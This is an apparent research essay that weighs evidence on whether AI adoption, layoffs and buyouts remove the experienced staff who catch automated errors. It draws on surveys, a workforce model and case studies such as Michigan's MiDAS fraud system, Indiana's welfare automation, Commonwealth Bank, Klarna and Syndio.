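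All three studies find that existing staff mostly kept their jobs, which is evidence against a mass departure of experienced people from firms that adopt AI. This may not be true everywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in AI-exposed work in California. A few firms may also have dismissed many of their experienced staff without noticeably changing averages taken across thousands of firms.

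### Which work managers would hand over

In a German experiment in mid-2026, Rost and Stephany (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026) asked managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing and information services when they would use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Each manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity. For a randomly chosen half of the managers, the extra work was standardized and clearly structured. For the rest, it required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving.

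When the work was complex, managers were less willing to use AI in place of a new entry-level employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also considered human oversight of the AI's output more important, but only by 0.15 points. Before reading about the hypothetical work, they were asked about their actual hiring plans. They expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced people over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. The researchers had predicted that managers would expect to increase their hiring of experienced people.

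These are stated intentions, and managers may act differently when they have a budget to meet. The result also depends on whether managers recognize complex work. The insurer's manager would probably have described all household claims as standardized, including the slow-leak claims that needed judgement. So an employer can keep people for work that looks difficult and still automate the task in which their knowledge mattered.

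### Laid-off workers who seldom used AI

Few records show whether employers that adopt AI dismiss a particular kind of person. The polling company Gallup has some evidence from the first quarter of 2026, reported by James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. Technology workers who had used AI less than once a month in their jobs were three times as likely to have lost them in a layoff as those who had used it at least monthly. Across all industries the difference was smaller:

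| | Out of work because of a layoff | Currently employed |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI once a year or less | 62% | 50% |
| Used AI frequently | 22% | 28% |
| Worked in technology | 13% | 6% |
| Worked fully remotely | 25% | 13% |

The difference in AI use remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff. But the survey compares people who are still out of work with people who have jobs. Someone who lost a job in January and found another by March counts as employed. If regular AI users find new jobs faster than other workers, they will be underrepresented among the unemployed even if employers laid off both groups at the same rate.

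If employers did lay off more of the people who seldom used AI, some of those people may have been weak performers who were slow to learn anything new. Others may have had jobs in which AI was little help, such as maintaining an old system or dealing with clients, and lost those jobs for unrelated reasons. Others may have tried AI, found mistakes in its output and gone back to doing the work themselves. James and Pendell acknowledge that skills, type of role or something unmeasured could explain the gap in layoffs.

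Only the loss of the last group would clearly weaken error detection, and rare use of AI is a poor way to identify that group. Someone who uses AI every day and checks all its output is also a sceptic, and has more chances to learn where it fails than a colleague who avoids it. But an employer that treated heavy AI use as a sign of good performance could penalize people for taking the time to check.

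Even a threefold difference in layoff risk might not change the mix of staff very much. In a hypothetical technology department of 1,000 people, 600 use AI regularly and 400 seldom do. Careful checkers make up 10 percent of the regular users (60 people) and 30 percent of the others (120 people). The department lays off 10 percent of the regular users and 30 percent of the others, without regard to who checks carefully. It loses 180 people, 42 of them careful checkers, and the share of careful checkers on the staff falls from 18 percent to about 17 percent. The larger problem is that the remaining 138 have to do the checking that 180 did before, probably with more AI output to read.

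So the Gallup result does not show whether layoffs removed weak performers, sceptics or neither. An employer could find out by planting known errors in AI output before a layoff, recording who caught them, and comparing the people it dismissed with those it kept. In 2025 MIT disowned a 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, so its claim that a laboratory using AI had dismissed scientists with weak judgement is not reliable evidence.

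### Microsoft's and Google's buyouts

Two of the largest AI companies offered buyouts in 2026. In the spring, Microsoft offered retirement buyouts to about 8,700 people, and about 30 percent, or some 2,600, accepted. That acceptance rate is close to the rates for Cornell's offer and two of the University of California's three offers. Microsoft's October offer went to as many as 60,000 people, nearly seven times as many, but the company expected fewer than 5 percent of them to accept. That would be under 3,000 people, so about as many might leave as in the spring.

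Low take-up is no protection against adverse selection. The 3,000 could include everyone who understands some old but important system, or none of them.

If the hiring patterns that Raymond and Dillon found have continued, a junior software engineer who leaves Microsoft has fewer job options than before Copilot, while one with long experience and a graduate degree is still in demand. An offer open to both would then appeal more to the experienced engineer. But Raymond and Dillon's data end more than a year before the October offer, and the market may have changed since.

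Microsoft reportedly excluded its security teams from the October offer. Part of a security team's job is to find faults that others have missed, so the exclusion would keep one important group of people who catch errors. But excluding teams can protect only knowledge that managers can locate on an organization chart. An engineer in the billing department who remembers why someone added a safeguard fifteen years ago could still accept the offer.

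Google has offered buyouts to one part of the company after another, and in 2026 extended them to five countries. A single take-up rate for the whole programme would combine employees whose job markets, employment laws and pensions differ greatly.

Take-up figures from either company can show how many people left but not how good they were at their jobs. To learn that, the company would have to compare the earlier ratings and promotions of employees who accepted the offer with those of eligible colleagues who stayed and of people who resigned in ordinary months.

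### Cuts that employers attribute to AI

News reports often measure AI's effect on jobs by counting the job cuts that employers attribute to AI. Catrinescu gives figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts announced by American employers. By the summer of 2026, employers had given AI as the reason for 116,175 of the 529,914 cuts announced that year, or 22 percent. AI had been the leading stated reason for five months in a row. Yet employers had announced 41 percent fewer total cuts and 37 percent more hiring than a year earlier.

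When Gallup asked people out of work because of a layoff to give the main reason in their own words, 1 percent named AI or automation. Many mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. James and Pendell note that AI may have influenced such decisions without anyone telling the workers.

The 22 percent and 1 percent figures differ partly because they cover different things. American employers made 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, according to official figures that Gallup quotes. At that rate, they would make about 15 million in eight months, and the 116,175 cuts attributed to AI would be less than 1 percent of that total. Most job losses evidently happen without an announcement that a tracking firm would count.

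The label is unreliable for other reasons too. An employer may cite AI because investors will like that explanation better than falling sales, or avoid citing it because staff and customers would object. It may cut jobs based on what it expects AI to do next year. It may also shrink an announced cut later, or carry it out by not replacing people who leave. Unannounced cuts could matter most for error detection. If an insurer buys an AI system and then stops replacing claims handlers, fewer people check more of the system's decisions each year, and counts of AI-attributed cuts will not include the lost jobs.

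### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

An employer that keeps all its experienced staff but stops training beginners will eventually lose the same knowledge as one that pays its veterans to leave. The loss is slower because it happens as staff retire. Catrinescu models how this could happen in a firm with two groups of staff. Juniors do the work that anyone can do acceptably with AI, and seniors do the work that still needs expert judgement. Juniors become seniors by practising the seniors' work without AI.

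Let *J* be the number of juniors, *u* the share of their work they delegate to AI, and *c* the share of the firm's tasks that AI covers. A subscript 0 marks the values in 2022, before AI. The rate at which juniors become seniors, compared with 2022, is

*F* = *J*(1 − *u*)(1 − *c*) ÷ [*J*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *c*<sub>0</sub>)]

In the main scenario, the number of juniors falls to 19 percent below its 2022 level in 2027, then recovers to about 3 percent below it by 2035, as AI lets juniors take on tasks that used to need a senior. But by then juniors delegate 57 percent of their work, and AI covers 57 percent of tasks, up from 50. The formula gives 0.97 × 0.43 × 0.86, or about 0.36, so the firm produces new seniors at little more than a third of the old rate.

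Suppose the firm had 100 seniors and five retired each year. Before AI, five juniors a year took their places, but at the 2035 rate fewer than two would. If that rate had applied from the start and the firm laid nobody off, it would have about 75 seniors after ten years and 60 after twenty.

The firm would not notice at first, because AI also reduces the number of seniors it needs. In the main scenario, the shortage begins in 2032. The lack of seniors leaves 1.5 percent of the firm's work undone or lost to poor quality by 2035, and 9 percent by 2050.

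Most of this loss comes from juniors delegating work to AI, not from the number of juniors. In the model, *F* would be 0.98 in 2035 if juniors did all their work without AI. An employer that resumed hiring graduates but had them pass everything to an AI system would therefore recover little of the loss. Catrinescu proposes giving juniors a fifth of the work that AI cannot do and having them do it unaided. That raises *F* to 0.59 in 2035 but reduces each year's output by about 4 percent because the work is poorer. A manager judged on this year's results has little reason to accept that reduction, though some employers may do so anyway. Catrinescu reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure a supply of future senior staff.

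A single firm could also hire seniors trained elsewhere, but not if every firm has stopped training them, and these recruits would not know the firm's own history. The model assumes that the remaining seniors always do the firm-specific work first, so in the model this work hardly suffers before 2050. This assumption is optimistic because the firm would have to know which work depends on its history and which people understand it.

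The model's dates deserve little weight. They come from a single-author working paper, and Catrinescu had to assume many of the values, including how fast AI takes over expert tasks and how much of a firm's expert work is specific to that firm. The 2027 low point follows from the assumed speed of adoption. The model also implies that by mid-2026 firms should have had 7 to 14 percent fewer seniors than in 2022, but payroll records show senior employment flat or rising in the same occupations. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to employers keeping experienced people they do not strictly need.

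## Case reports and surveys after automation and staff cuts

Reports on single organizations can describe in detail, sometimes with sworn testimony, how experienced staff left, an automated system made mistakes, and nobody stopped it for months. The useful questions about each case are who left and how, what the system got wrong, who noticed and how long that took, and whether the departures explain the delay.

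These organizations are a biased sample. Courts, auditors and reporters usually investigate automation after it has gone wrong, and an employer that cut its staff without trouble has little reason to publish an account. The cases can therefore show how staff cuts and errors are connected when they occur together, but not how often that happens.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that searched for fraudulent benefit claims and could also issue fraud findings. By then the agency had lost a third of its staff. The Associated Press's *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* (2012) put the cuts at 255 permanent employees and 177 part-time workers brought in during the recession. Officials blamed cuts in federal funding, though they also expected technology to streamline the work. CNNMoney's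 *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) similarly explains that fewer people were claiming benefits and that federal money for running the programme falls with the unemployment rate. It is unknown how the agency chose which permanent staff to dismiss or how good they were at their jobs.

Cournoyer reported in *Jobless Feel Pain as Michigan Cuts Unemployment Workers* that the agency was already answering fewer than 10 percent of more than a million calls in a single month as it prepared for more layoffs. The Associated Press (2013) reported that the agency's director told state senators the cuts had included 20 people whose main job was to attend hearings. A newspaper had just revealed that officials attended fraud hearings only when at least $15,000 was at stake.

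MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the system divided it equally among the 13 weeks, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020), an opinion in a lawsuit by people accused of fraud. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 early in one quarter and nothing after his layoff, according to a separate suit described by Bridge Magazine. Spread over 13 weeks, his pay came to about $724 a week, so he seemed to have worked while collecting benefits.

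Fraud also requires intent, which MiDAS could not judge. It sent people a questionnaire and treated a failure to reply within 10 or 14 days as proof of fraud. It did the same if they chose "I needed the money" as their reason for thinking they were entitled to benefits, even if they had answered that they had not given false information on purpose. Because the system searched six years of old claims, questionnaires often went to online accounts that people no longer had reason to check. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, that she owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

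The state later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

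Together that is about 70 percent. The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017). The rate varied widely between batches and was 47.5 percent among cases reviewed in the first months of 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

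In most of the reversed cases, the state concluded that it had overpaid the person but that the person had not intended to cheat. Examiners also reversed every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. The number of cases the computer decided alone is uncertain. The agency once estimated that automatic decisions might account for 14.8 percent of its fraud findings, but its 2017 count implies 64 percent. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of an automatic decision, because staff could handle some stages of a case and leave others to the computer.

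Claimants and their lawyers noticed the problem early, and so did some of the staff. Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Bridge Magazine that agency agents had warned him about the computer's decisions in 2014 and were making no progress with their own managers. Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*).

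Geskey was a defendant and had an interest in saying so. He also drafted the agency's letter to federal regulators defending automatic decisions. Another official testified that the two of them had investigated a suspected tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and found none. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, an appeals court later granted Geskey and the agency's director immunity without deciding whether the agency's forms were unlawful.

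The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then the system had been running for 22 months, and claimants had sued four months earlier. The US Department of Labor formally objected that November, and the state auditor criticized the agency's use of evidence the following April. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved $20 million in compensation for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

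The departures explain little of this delay, because people who still worked at the agency recognized the problem but could not get managers to act. One aim of the automation had been to reduce the influence of staff. A contractor had recommended it to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", and that reluctance might have prevented many of the false findings.

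Keeping all 1,200 employees might not have helped much either, since staff who decided cases by hand used the same rules as the computer. That may be why the state reversed 44 percent of the findings that investigators handled. That was still about half the rate for computer-only cases, which suggests that investigators caught some errors, unless the agency sent them the stronger cases.

The cuts may have slowed the discovery because the agency had dismissed the people who used to attend hearings, where a judge from outside the agency examined its evidence. The agency would still have received the judges' decisions, but those came slowly. According to a state audit described by FOX 17 (2016), the backlog of appeals began to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS, and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. When the agency eventually checked fraud cases that were before the administrative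 court, it confirmed only 8 percent of those it examined, according to Metro Times.

Managers had a simpler warning in their own statistics, which showed Michigan's fraud cases rising from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. But an agency that has bought a system to find fraud can easily see such an increase as a success, just as the insurer's manager would be pleased to see files closing faster.

### Indiana's welfare offices

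In Indiana, most of the welfare agency's staff kept working but stopped dealing with the families they knew. The state hired IBM in December 2006 to process applications and renewals for food assistance (SNAP), cash welfare for families (TANF) and Medicaid, which pays medical costs. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, according to *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023). Until then, each caseworker had looked after a set of families and guided them through the paperwork in person. After the change, caseworkers took tasks from a computerized queue, and applicants spoke to a different person every time they called.

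IBM's system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. It worked only with scanned documents, so clients had to resubmit papers that their local office already held. One missing document could lead to a denial. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letters that followed did not identify the mistake. Some call-centre workers fell so far behind that they recommended denying applications early to make their own figures look better. In a later court case, one woman described losing her Medicaid and then her food assistance because she had missed a renewal interview, even though she had phoned to explain that she was in hospital with terminal cancer.

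Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in the automated counties with enrolment in the counties IBM's system never reached, leaving out the two largest. Before October 2007, the two groups followed similar trends.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Change in enrolment after one year |
|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | −24% |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | −15% |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% |

Enrolment fell most for the benefits that people had to renew most often, and each renewal was another chance for the system to lose a document. The same pattern appeared among people who had been receiving all three benefits before the change. Over the next three years, their TANF enrolment fell by 11.5 percent and their SNAP enrolment by 4.2 percent, while their Medicaid enrolment hardly changed. The pattern is therefore not explained by the fact that TANF recipients were needier than the others and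 might have coped less well with a difficult system.

Some of the people who dropped out may have been ineligible, so the fall in enrolment does not show how many errors the system made. The governor had introduced it partly because of fraud. But people who left SNAP in the automated counties had incomes about 8 percent lower, and disability rates about 5 percent higher, than one would expect from the other counties. If the system had mainly removed people who no longer needed help, those who left should have been better off than expected. People who joined SNAP in the automated counties were also needier than expected, so the system seems to have screened new applicants better, keeping out some who were better off.

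Almost immediately after the first wave, callers could not get through, and by December 2007 about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed. The state still added 27 counties in March 2008 and 20 more in May. When it stopped expanding the system in January 2009, the backlog had grown to nearly 283,000 documents. It decided to end IBM's contract that December and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower in the affected counties than in the others.

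State officials kept adding counties while the backlog grew, so departures can't explain why the state took 15 months to stop. The change in how staff worked may explain much of the harm. A caseworker who had known a family for years could have guessed why a form was late and called them. Wu and Meyer can't separate the effect of losing that familiarity from the effects of poor training, lost documents and jammed phone lines, because they all happened at the same time.

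Indiana's experience suggests that an employer can keep the people who have firm-specific knowledge and still lose the use of it. If the insurer had kept its claims handler of nineteen years but assigned her to motor claims from a national queue, nobody in household claims would have remembered the slow-leak clause.

Indiana is also the only one of these cases with a proper comparison group, but Wu and Meyer could study it only because the system failed partway through. By 2016 every American state had introduced online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for food assistance, up from ten in 2002. Some of those states may have cut staff without losing accuracy, giving nobody a reason to sue them. Texas had a similar failure with a contractor but limited the damage by starting with two counties. It cancelled the contract in 2007 after the new system wrongly ended thousands of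 cases.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was answering calls. It reversed the decision the following month. The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had wrongly concluded it no longer needed the jobs.

The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Its staff told their union that they were getting more calls, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. This account comes from the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, and the union had an interest in the outcome. Both sides may have been right, because the total number of calls could have risen. For example, if customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have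 had 1,000 more to answer.

According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, the bank admitted that it had not fully considered its business needs, and it offered to let the affected staff keep their jobs or move to others. The known mistake was therefore management's estimate of how many people it needed. None of these accounts identifies a wrong answer the bot gave a customer.

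The bank took about a month to correct its mistake, compared with 22 months in Michigan. The employees who knew the workload was rising were still there to report it, and their union could take the dispute to Australia's employment tribunal. Even if they had left, the bank would still have seen longer queues, because customers who can't get through complain. A staff shortage is therefore much easier to discover than a series of plausible but wrong refusals.

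### Klarna and Syndio

Critics of AI layoffs most readily cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In a typical account, from Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), the company's headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400 as it declared that AI could do every human job and celebrated savings of $10 million. Customer satisfaction then fell sharply, and by mid-2025 the chief executive was hiring people again.

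This account does not separate people Klarna dismissed from people it did not replace after they left, and it gives no figures for customer satisfaction or wrong answers. A customer may be unhappy with a correct answer from a machine because she wanted to talk to a person. The claim that losing experienced agents made Klarna's service less accurate is so far only an allegation. Careerminds also sells services to companies making layoffs, and the story helps it argue that they should plan more carefully.

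The evidence on who left is better for Syndio, an American software and advisory company, because its chief executive described the episode herself. In *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026), she writes that Syndio eliminated several roles in May 2026 as it reorganized around AI. The people it dismissed included a labour economist who had worked there for five years. It also gave some of the remaining staff more responsibility and a quota, and assumed they would accept because other jobs were scarce. Within a few months, several of the people she had expected to keep had resigned.

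The people who resigned after the layoffs were ones the employer wanted to keep, much as Nyberg would have predicted, though the new quotas may have driven them out more than the layoffs did. In August the economist applied for one of the company's new openings and got it. Colacurcio does not report any AI error that went unnoticed in the meantime. She had misjudged her own staff, and she found out quickly because resignations are obvious.

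### Employers that report no trouble

The same Careerminds report comes closest to documenting success. Careerminds surveyed 600 human-resources professionals whose organizations had made layoffs in the previous twelve months. More than three-quarters said that some of those layoffs were due to technology such as AI. When asked about the results, 21.4 percent said that AI had fully taken over the roles with no operational problems, which is about 100 organizations if only those with AI layoffs answered the question. Another 66.1 percent said that automation had successfully replaced some of the roles but not all, and 12.3 percent said that the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved.

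The about 100 apparent successes help balance a handful of well-known failures, but a detailed account of even one of them would be more useful, particularly if it included error rates from before and after the cuts. Careerminds praises Tripadvisor, which gave routine questions to AI so that its support staff could concentrate on difficult ones. But Tripadvisor was not trying to shrink its workforce, so its experience does not show what happens when experienced people leave.

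The insurer's human-resources manager would also have answered "no operational problems", since nobody had noticed the wrong refusals. The survey can't distinguish an organization that made no more errors than before from one that had stopped noticing its errors.

*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a survey by the research and advisory firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80 percent had reduced their workforce, which leaves some 70 companies that had not. The reductions had no correlation with higher returns. Headlines presented this as a failure of AI layoffs, and it does count against the idea that such layoffs pay for themselves. But if there was no correlation in either direction, the companies that cut staff did no worse than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the cuts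 generally removed something vital. Returns are a crude measure, however, and a company can earn them for years while its error detection gets worse.

### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Many articles on AI layoffs cite the share of employers that regret the cuts. These figures usually come from firms that sell something to worried employers. Careerminds, for example, sells software for planning workforce changes and outplacement services, which help dismissed workers find new jobs. Its survey ran from 12 to 14 February 2026, according to a methodology note that Innovative Human Capital reproduces.

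Its main claim is that nine in ten companies would rethink their AI layoffs. That total combines 41.2 percent who would definitely approach them differently and 50.3 percent who would make selective changes, such as cutting different roles. It therefore counts a manager who would have kept one more analyst the same as one who regrets the layoffs altogether. Only 8.4 percent would change nothing, but few people looking back on any large decision would say they got every detail right.

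In 30.9 percent of organizations in the report, bringing the roles back cost more than cutting them had saved, while 42.4 percent broke even and 26.7 percent came out ahead. These figures appear under another heading that they do not support, which states that 75 percent of organizations found that the cuts cost more than they saved.

Just under a quarter of the 600 people in Careerminds' sample had made layoffs that they did not attribute to technology. The report does not compare their rate of regret with that of respondents who did attribute their layoffs to technology. If the two rates were the same, the regret would have little to do with AI.

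Some of the answers bear on error detection. When respondents were asked why the layoffs had disappointed them, 54.6 percent said the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected, 32.9 percent said they had lost critical skills, and 28.1 percent said the remaining staff could not fill the gap. If respondents who had no problems skipped this question, the first figure falls to about 43 percent of all those who replaced people with AI. Even so, many employers seem to have underestimated how much checking would remain, which is a reason to worry about dismissing people who are good at it.

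The survey does not show whether the lost skills belonged to long-serving staff. Respondents named entry-level jobs as the most affected about twice as often as mid-level ones (31.5 percent against 15.6 percent), which fits the hiring data better than it fits a loss of long-serving staff.

Figures on rehiring differ widely because they answer different questions:

| Firm behind the figure | What it reports | Share of whom |
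|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | Rehired for at least a quarter of the roles cut | 68% of companies that made AI-led layoffs |
| Robert Half | Cut positions after adopting AI, then added them back | 30% of employers |
| Forrester | Half of AI-attributed layoffs will be reversed | A forecast, not a count |

The Robert Half figure is from April 2026, as reported by Colacurcio. Robert Half is a staffing firm, so it earns money when employers hire. Its 30 percent is a share of employers in general, many of which may never have cut a job because of AI, whereas Careerminds surveyed only organizations that had recently made layoffs. The two results may therefore be closer than they appear.

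Forrester, another research and advisory firm, issued its forecast in late 2025 for the period up to 2027. Recruiting News Network also reports a Forrester finding that 55 percent of employers regret making technology-driven staff cuts. That figure is hard to interpret without the wording of the question and the number of respondents. It could include everyone who would have handled the cuts a little differently, as the Careerminds total does.

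According to Careerminds, employers who rehired usually did so within six months, and only 2.1 percent waited more than a year. Most of them rehired too soon to have discovered hidden errors that build up slowly. They more likely ran short of people to do the visible work, as Commonwealth Bank did. As with the rehiring that followed government cuts, many may have hired someone new instead of getting the same person back, as Syndio did.

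### What the remaining staff see and say

Human-resources managers are not well placed to see errors, and employees who do the work might give different answers. Roy (2025), in *The AI efficiency illusion*, writes that 77 percent of employees who survive layoffs see more operational errors afterwards and that 74 percent become less productive themselves. Roy, who runs a software company, does not name the survey behind these numbers. Employees who have just seen colleagues laid off may also be quicker to notice mistakes, or may blame the layoffs for mistakes that were already happening.

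Roy accuses companies of "firing the overseers" just as they adopt systems that need watching. Roy cites cuts among middle managers and compliance staff, and employers who expect a shortage of compliance skills, but does not identify an AI error that one of the dismissed people would have caught. The connection between those departures and any harm is therefore again only alleged.

None of these surveys can measure what employees deliberately keep to themselves. A claims handler who expects an AI system to replace her has little reason to write down what she knows about an old clause, because that would make her easier to replace. She may also stop reporting the system's mistakes if she thinks her reports help train it. If she then leaves, her employer might report in a later survey that it had lost critical skills, but only if someone else had heard of the clause. To find out how common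 this is, researchers would have to ask staff anonymously, before the cuts, what they had left out of the instructions they wrote for the new system.
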